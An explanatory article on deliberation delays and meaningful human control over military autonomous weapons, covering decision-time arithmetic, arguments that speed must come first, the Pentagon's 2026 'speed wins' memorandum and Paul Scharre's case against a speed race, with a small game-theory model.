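# Deliberate Delay Before Irreversible Military Action, and the Debate over Meaningful Human Control

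## What a deliberation delay is and who decides to use force

A deliberation delay is any rule, design or force posture that ensures people have time to think before a military uses force. The idea is part of a wider debate about machines in war. Armed forces use software to find, rank and sometimes attack targets, and some of this happens faster than a person can follow. Some officers and analysts want more speed. Others insist that people understand a weapon, and influence it, enough to be responsible for what it does. They call this meaningful human control. A smaller group also wants to guarantee the responsible person time to think. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade but, as Anews reports, still disagree on whether any new rules should be binding.

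On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was responsible for passing such reports up the chain of command. *Army of None* (Paul Scharre, 2018) recounts that he rang the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing, put the odds of a real attack at about even, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set off the alarm. Petrov used his few minutes to get evidence from a second, independent source, which is the main benefit people hope to gain from a delay. He had no authority to launch anything, but he worked near the start of the chain, where he could decide whether to pass a report up.

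### The steps of an attack

In a hypothetical missile strike on a truck carrying a rocket launcher, a drone's camera first picks up the vehicle. An analyst or a program identifies it as a launcher. Someone tracks it and adds it to a list of possible targets. Staff officers choose a weapon, estimate the harm to nearby civilians and check the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a force may shoot. An authorized commander approves the strike. A crew releases the missile, which flies for seconds or minutes before it hits.

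People hold different powers at different points in this sequence. The commander can approve or refuse. The crew can still hold fire if a bus pulls up beside the truck. After release, an operator can sometimes steer the missile away if it has a data link and there is time, which amounts to a veto. In the last seconds, people can only watch. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) stresses how much still happens in the middle of the sequence, since even hypersonic and stealth systems depend on deliberate targeting cycles, command authorities and rules of engagement before anyone fires them.

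Software can be used at any of these steps, and what it is called depends on which one. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to approve. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that such systems help commanders and planners but do not carry out attacks themselves. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows the wording of Directive 3000.09, the United States Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the definition depends on the human role in targeting, not on the weapon's technology. A drone whose pilot chooses every target from a distant base is therefore not an autonomous weapon, but a weapon without artificial intelligence may be one. The person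 who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

People usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle from sensing to firing. The examples below come from Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the American policy.

| Position | What the person can do | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
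| In the loop | Approve or refuse each attack | No attack happens | The Predator drone |
| On the loop | Stop an attack that will otherwise proceed | The attack goes ahead | Defences of ships and bases against rockets and missiles |
| Out of the loop | Neither | The attack goes ahead | The Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it |

More than thirty countries already had supervised, on-the-loop weapons when Scharre wrote, mostly because incoming rockets leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.

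The positions describe formal powers, which can give a person very little actual control. Scharre watched researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California fly two swarms of ten drones against each other, with real manoeuvres and simulated shots. Each swarm had a human commander, who could choose among four behaviours (wait, follow, attack, land) and give the order to start. The swarms met within seconds. After that the commander only watched, and the overlapping icons on his screen made it hard to tell who was winning.

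Something similar can happen to a person who is firmly in the loop. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software that sorts images and surfaces likely targets discards the alternatives before anyone sees them. The officer then makes a sound choice among the options on the screen, but the software has already removed the right one. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) goes further, arguing that by the time a system asks its overseer to approve or veto a specific strike, the request comes far too late. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a crew that sees the bus can still save the people in it. But an extra minute to consider a single recommendation at the moment of approval is of little use to an officer who cannot see the rejected hypotheses or who lacks a second sensor like the one Petrov consulted.

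### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible when no one can undo or recall its main effects once it has begun. In practice this comes in degrees.

A commander who sends a drone towards a border can call it back, though the flight uses fuel and the other side may have seen it. Operators can redirect some missiles in flight, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so its launch is the irreversible moment. A death cannot be undone, but the military that caused it can still stop, admit the error and change its procedures. A nuclear exchange kills on a scale that nothing can repair, and it may destroy the governments and communication lines needed to stop it. Perhaps for this reason, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly declared that they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI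 (2025).

Military moves well short of firing can also be hard to reverse. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, proposes four questions for a government that is about to act on a warning from an AI system: whether others can see the response, whether the government can reverse it if later information changes its assessment, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it rules out options before anyone is confident about what the warning means. RSIS does not recommend waiting in every case, because delay carries unacceptable risks in some crises.

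A reversible step can reduce the time available for the next decision. *When Human in the Loop Isn't the Same as Human Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a commander in the Indo-Pacific whose system reports 94 per cent certainty that a ship has hostile intent and recommends moving into an intercept position. She has ninety seconds to decide. She can reverse the move by turning around, but the other captain will have seen it, and the ships will be closer together, so each side will have less time to respond if the other fires.

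### How much time there is

Available decision time is the time from first warning to the last useful moment to act, less the time needed to detect, report and carry out the action:

available decision time = (last useful moment − first warning) − (detection + reporting + execution)

The last useful moment is the latest time at which completing the action would still do any good. The first warning is the first physical sign that a sensor could register, so the time taken to detect it counts against the time available.

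To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a missile flying just above the sea crosses a ship's radar horizon 20 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second. The ship must destroy it at least 2 kilometres out, which leaves 18 kilometres, or 60 seconds. The radar and its operators need 10 seconds to establish that the object is a missile, 5 seconds to report it to the person who decides, and 25 seconds to fire an interceptor and have it arrive. These steps take 40 seconds, so that person has 20 seconds to think.

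If the missile flies twice as fast, the window shrinks to 30 seconds. The fixed delays still total 40 seconds, so the available decision time is minus 10 seconds. Doubling the speed removes all the decision time, not just half of it. No rule about human approval can restore that time, so either a machine must fire under standing permission or the ship must detect the missile sooner.

Faster software, by contrast, can leave more time to decide. If a better classifier cuts detection from 10 seconds to 2, the captain in the first case has 28 seconds instead of 20. Her navy decides whether she gets to use the extra time, and it could instead tell crews to fire 8 seconds earlier. The time allowed is even more a matter of choice for an attacker, who often sets the limit. A parked truck may stay where it is for an hour, but the approving officer may have only half a minute to consider it because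 forty other targets are waiting.

Even when there is time to pause, pausing can do more harm than good. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed attack is a mistake and that a pause would expose it, and let *H* be the harm of going ahead with the mistaken attack. Let *r* be the chance that the pause lets the target escape or the enemy strike first, and let *L* be the resulting loss. The pause is worthwhile when *q* × *H* is larger than *r* × *L*. Irreversibility makes *H* large, but *L* can be just as final, since a ship that waits too long to fire can be sunk. Much of the debate over deliberation delays is about *q* and *r*, or whether people catch more errors when they have more time and whether the side that waits gets hit.

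### Five kinds of delay

Proposals for a pause differ in what triggers it, in who can end it, and above all in what happens when nobody acts.

A minimum review period blocks approval until a set time has passed, such as the five-second minimum that ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* discusses for American autonomous systems. If the operator is absent or confused, no attack takes place. But an operator can let the time pass without reviewing anything, so the Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests adding a prompt that shows the key evidence and asks what would change the assessment.

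A veto period reverses the default. The system announces a target and attacks when a countdown ends unless someone stops it. An operator who does not respond, whether because the data link is lost or because they are unsure, has in effect agreed to the strike. Navies accept this for air defence because waiting for approval would let the missile in. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships has a related safeguard without a countdown, a Fire Inhibit Switch that lets the crew keep the weapons from firing.

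An automatic halt does not depend on anyone noticing the danger. The model is the stock exchange's circuit breaker, which suspends trading when prices move too far too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version. Once the intensity of a conflict passes a preset threshold, the operational scope of AI systems would shrink automatically, giving commanders time to assess the situation. This is meant to prevent a "flash war", in which machines on opposing sides escalate against each other faster than people can intervene. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares such a war to the flash crashes of financial markets. Unlike an exchange, which can stop all trading, an army can halt only its own machines.

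Required consultation means that the decision-maker must consult a second officer, a legal adviser, a higher headquarters or conceivably another government before acting. It has no fixed length, and a workable rule has to cover cases where the other party never answers. The closest proposal for consultation between states is looser. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would set up a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Such a forum might calm a crisis after an accident, but it would count as a deliberation delay only if the parties had to use it before they fired.

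The remaining kind is a force posture that removes the need for haste by lengthening the time available to decide, without requiring anyone to wait. In the example of the ship, an aircraft whose radar spots the slower missile at 38 kilometres instead of 20 raises the time for thought from 20 seconds to 80. The nuclear counterpart is a missile force that can survive an attack, such as one on submarines at sea. A government that trusts its weapons to survive has less reason to launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before it lands. Posture is the expensive option. It is also the only one of the five that creates time where the formula gives a negative number, while review periods, veto periods and consultation all use time that someone must already have.

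### The word "latency"

Writers on this subject also speak of latency, and they mean at least three things by it.

Engineers use "delay" to mean lag, the interval between an event and the arrival of usable data about it. ARI notes that American systems already allow for this lag in their engagement logic. Lag does not help people deliberate, because it lengthens detection and reporting in the formula, and they cannot consider data they have not received.

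"Strategic latency" is a term from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, for a technology's unrealised potential to shift the balance of power. It grew out of nuclear latency, the question of how a country with nuclear power might move to nuclear weapons. Lindsay, in *Thoughts on LLNL Strategic Latency Report*, describes it as the more general problem of converting advanced science into game-changing military applications. *Strategic Latency and World Order* (Davis, 2011) is an early and full account. Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at Livermore, used the term for a condition in which technologies that could give military or economic advantage remain untapped, and he was struck by how common the condition is. Scores of countries ran nuclear power reactors, but only nine had acquired a nuclear arsenal. His example of latency as a hedge was Japan, which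 had plutonium and a civilian rocket programme but had not built a bomb.

Davis then edited a book on the subject with Ronald Lehman, a former director of Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, and Michael Nacht, a Berkeley professor and former assistant secretary of defense. *Strategic Latency and World Power* (2014) covered 3D printing, lasers and robotics, according to LLNL's *Laboratory publishes national security book*. The book's definition of strategic latency, quoted in Diplomatic Courier's *Emerging Technologies, Strategic Latency, and China's Rapid Rush Towards Innovation*, stressed the capacity of science and technology to produce "game-changing threats". The term's meaning later broadened. According to Blanken and Davis's *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, a 2018 volume by Davis and Nacht divided the subject into red (what technology offers enemies),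 white (the commercial market) and blue (what it offers the United States and its allies). By the time of the panel summarised in NSI's *Strategic Latency* (2019), Davis was including any technology, new or old, that someone might exploit to shift the global balance of power.

The interval Davis had in mind is the years or centuries between an invention and its use as a weapon, not a pause before firing. He wrote in 2011 that stagnant periods can be a blessing because they give people room to adapt, and that latent capabilities should stay latent for as long as possible. This may explain how the phrase could shift in meaning.

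The third meaning, a built-in delay that protects human judgement, is recent. The Effective Altruism Forum essay credits this use of "Strategic Latency" to a 2026 working paper by Burak Oktenli. The Cove's *Burak Oktenli* describes him as an independent researcher on human-machine authority in military systems. This usage does not appear to come from Scharre, although his interest in the speed of war makes it easy to credit him with it. The index of his *Army of None* has no entry for latency, and the nearest term it lists is "circuit breaker", with human intervention as one example.

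## The case that speed must come first

Opponents of compulsory pauses mostly point to combat in which a few seconds decide who survives. They accept that deliberation has some value, but argue that an enemy will not wait for it, so a force that has to pause gives the enemy those seconds. The argument is older than military artificial intelligence, and most versions of it draw on John Boyd.

### Boyd's decision cycle

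Boyd was an American fighter pilot and air force colonel who developed a theory of conflict in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in long briefings. He described fighting as a cycle, which officers call the OODA loop. A pilot observes what is happening, orients himself (works out what it means, using his training and experience), decides what to do, and acts. The pilot's action changes the situation, so both he and his opponent have to observe again.

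If one pilot completes the cycle in ten seconds and his opponent needs twenty, the faster pilot has moved twice by the time the slower one turns to meet a threat. The slower pilot is then reacting to a position his opponent has already left. He has to make sense of this surprise as well as the original threat, so his next cycle takes even longer and the faster pilot's advantage grows. Officers call this getting inside an opponent's loop. Boyd cared more about the opponent's growing confusion than about any single shot.

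When software speeds up the other steps in a decision cycle, the human decision takes up a larger share of it. Suppose a headquarters needs 60 seconds to observe and orient, 10 for an officer to decide and 5 to act (the numbers are invented). The officer takes up 13 per cent of the 75-second cycle. If software cuts observing and orienting to 1 second, the cycle lasts 16 seconds and the officer takes up more than 60 per cent of it. A compulsory five-second pause would lengthen the old cycle by 7 per cent and the new one by 31 per cent. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, builds its case on this effect. It argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person sits at the "decide" step, and that an enemy who removes the person has no such limit.

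Boyd's work supports putting speed first less strongly than this suggests. He treated orientation as the most important step, because a pilot who misreads the situation and hurries only makes his mistakes sooner. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, published by INSS at the National Defense University, makes a similar argument. It predicts that commanders will gain less from making individual decisions faster than from keeping people and software in step with each other and with a changing battlefield.

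### What automatic defences do, and what is left for the crew

The best evidence that some decisions must be made faster than people can make them is that armed forces have already handed them to machines, in the supervised defences against rockets and missiles mentioned earlier. The crew's share of the decisions varies between these systems.

On a ship with the Aegis system, radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer compares each object's speed, height and course with firing rules that the crew has chosen. In most modes, a person must still act before the ship fires a missile. In the most automatic mode, which Scharre describes in *Army of None*, the system fires at any object that fits the rules. The captain decides beforehand which rules to load and when to activate them. The crew then watches the system, ready to stop it from firing with the Fire Inhibit Switch.

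Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, gives its operators a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer engages whatever it has classified as a threat unless the operator intervenes. Crews have used automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for an operator to order each engagement. The operator can correct a classification or order a ceasefire, which stops new launches. A "hold fire" order also requires the crew to destroy interceptors already in flight if they can.

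Counter-rocket guns protect bases from mortar shells and rockets. A radar picks up the shell, a computer works out its arc, and a rapid-firing gun shoots small explosive rounds into its path. The crew's main job is to make sure no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, and they can stop the gun.

Vehicle protection systems such as the Israeli Trophy leave the crew even less to decide. Radar panels on a tank detect an incoming rocket, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second, barely longer than a person needs to react to a flash of light. The crew can choose when to switch the system on, and can keep it off when their own infantry are close by.

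In all of these systems, people do most of their thinking before the attack. A captain can spend an afternoon on a firing rule, ask a lawyer about it and test it in a simulator. Supporters of automatic defence can fairly argue that automation lets people deliberate when they have time, and that a compulsory pause before firing would make them deliberate during an attack, when they do it worst.

### A raid of ten missiles

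The ship in the previous section's example faced one missile. Attackers often launch many at once, which leaves the defender less time to respond to each.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ship first sees a missile at 30 kilometres. The missile flies at 300 metres a second, and the ship must stop it at least 5 kilometres out:

(30 km − 5 km) ÷ 0.3 km/s ≈ 83 seconds

The radar takes 10 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor takes 20 to reach its target. That leaves the captain 53 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together and she considers them one at a time, she has about 5 seconds for each.

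A compulsory five-second pause for each of the ten missiles would use up 50 of her 53 seconds. With a ten-second pause, she could deal with only five missiles, and the other five would get through however good her judgement was. She could instead spend all the time on one order covering the whole raid, but then she would be deciding whether the ship is under attack, which is close to deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode.

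At 1 kilometre a second, the missiles cover the same 25 kilometres in 25 seconds, but tracking and interception still take 30 seconds. That leaves no time to decide whether to fire at even one missile, so the ship again relies on standing permission to fire.

The example also shows how a known pause could invite an attack. An enemy who learns that the captain must spend ten seconds on each missile knows that at least one missile in a salvo of six will get through. Keeping the rule secret would keep him from knowing this, but then the rule could not reassure a rival, and outsiders could not check that anyone follows it.

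A broader version of this worry appears in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025), two scholars at China's National Defense University, ask whether a military could give artificial general intelligence (AI on a par with human intelligence) the authority to fire intelligent weapons. If not, they write, the weapons will deter far less. They then ask whether anyone can leave human life and death to machines, and conclude that AI must remain under human control. They present a dilemma, and their remark about deterrence is a conjecture about weapons that did not exist when they wrote. The arithmetic of the salvo is stronger support for the idea that pauses invite attack, and it holds wherever the pause applies to defensive fire.

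### Whether people spoil a fast system

A more ambitious argument holds that people make a machine-speed force worse even when they have some time. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make it in their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up further.

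Hill and Gerras dispute the common assumption that people and machines do better together because they are good at different things. They accept for the sake of argument that people have better judgement, but argue that it will not help if people have to exercise it at the wrong pace. In an intense war, many sensors and unmanned weapons will require decisions faster than officers can make them, so decisions will queue up, each more out of date than the last.

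An officer who reviews targets slightly too slowly can fall far behind. In a hypothetical case, if a proposed target arrives every 4 seconds and she needs 5 seconds to review each one, then after ten minutes 150 have arrived and she has reviewed 120. With 30 still waiting, she reaches the newest one two and a half minutes later. By then, a truck moving at 15 metres a second has gone more than 2 kilometres.

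Officers in her position will improvise, according to Hill and Gerras. Some will approve recommendations in bundles and lose track of what they contain. Others will accept whatever the software proposes, or change its settings without permission so that it asks them less often. Because the parts of such a system depend closely on one another, a small shortcut in one part can cause a serious failure in another. The force still reports that a person is in the loop, although the machine is making the decisions. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable.

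Their account of how overloaded people behave is plausible, and they support it with testimony from a real war as well as the comedy. They quote Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, an AI system reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Another recalled hearing that 36,000 more targets were waiting. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need 200 hours to review them.

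But this example does not fit the conclusion very well. Hill and Gerras assume that nobody can slow the "decision clock", which is true when missiles are coming in. The Israeli military created the queue in Gaza itself. The Cipher Brief cites reporting that operators there were under extreme pressure to strike at a high pace, but the people applying that pressure could have reduced it. A commander with too many targets and too few reviewers can add reviewers or attack fewer targets.

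The Cipher Brief piece argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that a person who only rubber-stamps the software's choices slows a force down without making it safer. It recommends that a military either slow a system or narrow its scope until someone can properly check its work, or admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly. A minimum pause fits the first option only if the officer can use the time to check the system's work.

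### The lives that delay can cost

The moral case for speed is that waiting can kill people too. If a gun crew has to approve each shot at an incoming mortar shell, the shell lands on the soldiers sleeping in the base. If an officer takes another minute to decide whether to strike a truck carrying a rocket launcher, the truck may fire on a town in that time.

Delay can also endanger civilians near the target. A street that was empty when the drone filmed it may have a bus in it a minute later. An officer who pauses and then relies on the old footage has made the attack more dangerous, so a pause is useful only if the officer checks the street again before attacking.

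Some supporters go further and expect machines to be more humane. Jacob Scott, a US Army chaplain, suggests in *The Iron Triangle* that autonomous weapons might in some ways cause less suffering and fewer unintended civilian deaths. He offers no data, and his main point is that moral objections have rarely stopped armed forces from developing a weapon. He suspects that limits on autonomy may not survive faster combat and more capable enemies. Hill and Gerras add that an AI built to take account of risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by an AI. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, who found that people saw job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. If officers react to targets in the same way, a person with a machine adviser could be harsher than expected. But hiring is very different from military targeting,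 and the finding doesn't show whether a machine deciding alone would do better.

In the earlier test, all these arguments concern *r* × *L*, the chance that a pause leads to a loss multiplied by the size of that loss. Both are high for the mortar shell. For the truck, they depend on what it is about to do. The chance that a pause would expose a mistake, *q*, is also higher for the truck, because it is much easier to misjudge whether a truck is a threat than whether a falling shell is.

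### The Pentagon's "speed wins" policy

The American government adopted much of this language in January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". It told them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI systems not reliably doing what their users intend.

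The memorandum is mainly about how fast the department adopts technology. It calls for new AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a monthly board that can waive any internal requirement not set by statute. It does not specify how long an officer should spend on a strike. The most relevant part is the Agent Network project, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The department also wants monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for its leading projects.

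The US Navy's strategy of July 2026 repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Its central measure is "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response or adaptation. Such a measure could put pressure on human review without anyone ordering it, because any pause for thought before the response makes the figure worse, even if it prevents a mistake.

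Yet the largest time savings often have little to do with the moment of approval. The Decoder mentions a navy program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Planners could spend an hour checking the result and still save almost 159 hours. In *From Data to Victory*, published in an American military journal, Goldman and Grossman (2026) call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race". They want militaries to compete on how well they collect data, build models from it and use those models.

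Others who value speed want to keep people involved but vary their role. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that decision speed will prove decisive and that commanders should be able to exercise authority "at machine speed". In her scheme, a person approves actions that could escalate a conflict, and only supervises where the machine needs to take the initiative. A pause before escalatory actions might suit this scheme, but a uniform pause would not.

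### Battlefield singularity and hyperwar

Chinese military writers have taken the argument about speed furthest. Some of them foresee a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for the human mind to follow. Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his later book *Four Battlegrounds*, quotes at length an article in which Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College predicts that people will then have to give up most decisions to machines. John Allen, a retired American general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, describe a similar future under the name "hyperwar".

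Americans who want more speed often cite such writing, since a rival that removes people from its decisions could force everyone else to follow. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, has asked what the United States would do about such a rival. The evidence that China is becoming one is mixed. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military thinking about AI, Kania (2017) found that officers openly discussed removing people from decisions, but she found no settled doctrine. She also noted that Chinese commanders dislike delegating even to their own subordinates, which could make them reluctant to delegate to machines. But that same dislike could equally make machines attractive to leaders who distrust their officers.

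Later evidence is also mixed. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China's AI Arsenal*, examined thousands of the PLA's procurement requests and found growing interest in AI that assists and accelerates decisions. They suggest that the PLA may be tempted to use it in place of a weak and inexperienced officer corps. But Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the *PLA Daily* and found that articles insisting on the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim counted keywords in an official newspaper, so his figures show what the institution is willing to endorse, which may differ from what it would do in a war. DT Next also reported that at the end of 2024 the same newspaper favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", which could leave a commander with final authority over the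 plan but no view of the individual shots.

Scharre himself thinks a battlefield singularity is unlikely in the near or medium term, and that any such shift would probably take decades. The possibility is therefore a poor reason to reject a pause for the weapons armies have now, though it is a reasonable concern when designing the next ones.

### Where the physics of missile defence stops

Critics mainly reply that the speed-first case generalises from an unusual kind of combat. In missile defence, the defender has to fire before the enemy's missile arrives and cannot extend that deadline. The target is also fairly easy to recognise, because few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 1 kilometre a second. A mistaken shot usually just wastes an interceptor, although the result can be much worse, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

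Most attacks on people, vehicles and buildings differ in all these respects. The attacker usually chooses when to strike, as with the parked truck. The target may look like something innocent, and a mistake kills people who were no threat. American policy already reflects this difference. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review for many autonomous weapons but exempts supervised systems that defend ships, bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Cipher Brief piece also accepts the distinction. It limits its argument to a specific class of decisions and starts with computer networks, where attackers have begun to exploit newly disclosed flaws within a day and a defender can often undo a bad software patch.

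Advocates of speed can answer that the boundary between defence and attack is blurred. A mobile launcher, for example, may fire and drive off. But if its crew needs five minutes to leave, a five-second pause uses less than 2 per cent of the time available, and even a minute of review leaves four minutes. Cases in which machines fight other machines are harder. Scharre expects militaries to automate wherever shooting a split second sooner greatly improves the chance of survival, as it might for two armed robots that meet at a street corner. Jamming creates a different difficulty, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval, however long the rules allow for it. Requiring a person to review each attack would in effect forbid such a drone to attack.

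## Paul Scharre's case against a race in speed

Paul Scharre, who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger, accepts much of the argument for speed. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he wrote that reacting faster is as powerful an advantage now as it was 2,500 years ago. But he worries that when both sides pursue speed, each will automate to keep up with the other, and both will leave to machines decisions they would have preferred to make themselves, without either gaining a lasting lead.

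Scharre often returns to Robert Work's question about how to respond to a rival that removes people from its decisions. Work asked it in May 2016, while still in office, at the Atlantic Council's *2016 Global Strategy Forum*. He imagined that America's competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people to decide. If the Terminators decide faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" If the first shot settles a fight, the faster force can win even when it is less careful, so a military cannot ignore a rival's machines just because they make mistakes.

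In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre described the public position of Work and General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the American military. They said that people would stay in control for now, but that if others removed people from control and became faster, the United States might have to think about its response. Selva wanted people to remain in control but did not offer to sign a treaty or to have a person approve every shot.

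### An arms race without the spending

In his early pieces, Scharre wrote freely of militaries racing. He became more exact in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published in the *Texas National Security Review*. He took his test from the scholar Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as growth in military spending of more than 10 per cent a year in real terms, against a usual 4 or 5 per cent. Military AI did not come close to meeting that test. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at 5 billion dollars in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later Carnegie Council podcast, Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent and said that spending at that level did not even make AI a priority.

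Spending is a poor measure of a race in speed, however. Developing software can be expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing, so an army can become much faster without a visible jump in its budget. Scharre therefore borrows a second meaning of "arms race" from biology, where predators and prey evolve in response to each other. Gazelles become faster, then cheetahs do, and the cheetahs catch gazelles as often as before.

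Scharre explains the politics of the race with an older idea, the security dilemma, which says that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose two rivals each need 60 seconds to answer an attack (the numbers are invented). One automates part of its response and gets down to 20 seconds. The other feels exposed and does the same. Neither now has an advantage, but officers on both sides have lost 40 seconds in which they might have noticed a mistake. If both continue to 2 seconds, they are still level, and the officers have no part in the response.

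Scharre answers an objection he takes from the political scientist Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure is not always bad because it may deter an attack. The harm comes when the rival reacts in a way that leaves both sides worse off. Scharre cites poison gas in the First World War as a precedent. Germany pursued it partly out of fear of French research, and it caused more suffering for soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

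### Escalation, and how a war would end

Scharre points out that, in Boyd's terms, a country's own forces could operate inside its leaders' decision cycle. A government might still be working out what a clash at sea meant after its ships had responded and the other side had responded in turn. The leaders would be confused like Boyd's slower pilot, but their own side would have caused the confusion.

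In his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Scharre explained why this is the part of a war he most wants people to handle. In a crisis, governments give vague orders, such as telling a captain that she may use force to defend her ship but must not start a war. She may not know exactly what that means, but she can do her best because she understands what her government fears. Scharre is unsure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way. He admits to being "a little bit conservative" on the point, and his argument could weaken as the systems improve.

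The need for such judgement continues after a war begins. Scharre notes that Russia and Ukraine have fought each other almost without restraint, while Russia and NATO have been careful about how far they provoke each other. When Russian drones flew into NATO airspace, he took it as deliberate. If such drones were autonomous, nobody outside Moscow, and perhaps nobody inside it, could be sure whether an incursion was intended.

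An incident that Scharre described in 2018 shows how human involvement can help governments settle a confrontation. The Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Washington protested, and China returned the drone, explaining that someone junior had acted without permission. Whether or not that was true, both governments could accept the explanation. Scharre then imagines a Chinese robot seizing an American one that is programmed to shoot anything that grabs it. Both governments would have to explain an exchange of fire that neither had decided on.

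Scharre gives as much attention to how a war ends as to how it escalates. "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" he asks in the interview, and he says there are no good answers yet. One practical difficulty is recalling weapons that have lost contact with their crews. The Israeli Harpy drone can search for radars for up to two and a half hours. If a crew launches one at 11:30, loses contact with it, and the two governments agree to a ceasefire at noon, the drone may keep searching until 2:00. The lost link causes this problem more than speed does, but speed would make it worse. If the other side's machines return fire at once, a single drone could restart the war before anyone had explained the attack.

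Scharre also doubts, on political grounds, that robot armies could settle a war by fighting bloodless battles. Wars often end when one side will not bear any more suffering, and he expects people will still have to suffer and die before leaders give in.

He also concedes that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, although there are many of miscalculation. His warning about escalation is therefore a forecast about machines that armies have barely used, and past wars can support it only indirectly.

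### The race as a two-player game

A small game can show when a race in speed would start. The model is not Scharre's, and its payoffs are invented. States A and B each choose between staying slow, which keeps people in control, and going fast, which hands most decisions to machines. A state that goes fast loses *a* from machine error. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| | B stays slow | B goes fast |
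|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | 3 | 0 |
| A goes fast | 4 − *a* | 2 − *a* |

If only one state goes fast, it gains an edge and gets a payoff of 4, before accounting for machine errors, while the slow state gets 0. If both go fast, neither has an edge, and each has less control over escalation than if both had stayed slow. Each then gets 2 instead of 3, even if the machines make no errors.

When *a* is below 1, each state does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. With *a* at 0.5, going fast gets A 3.5 instead of 3 against a slow rival, and 1.5 instead of 0 against a fast one. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1.5 each, half of what they would have had if both had stayed slow. This is the clearest case of Scharre's trap, because neither state has made a mistake.

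When *a* is between 1 and 2, each state wants to do whatever the other does. With *a* at 1.5, staying slow is better against a slow rival (3 against 2.5), and going fast is better against a fast one (0.5 against 0). What A does then depends on what it expects. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will go fast, its average payoffs are:

staying slow: 3 × (1 − *p*)

going fast: (4 − *a*) × (1 − *p*) + (2 − *a*) × *p* = 4 − *a* − 2*p*

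Staying slow is better as long as *p* is less than *a* − 1. If *a* is 1.5, A does better to stay slow when it thinks the chance of a fast rival is below 50 per cent. If *a* is 1.2, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, so a rumour about the other side's plans might be enough to make A start automating.

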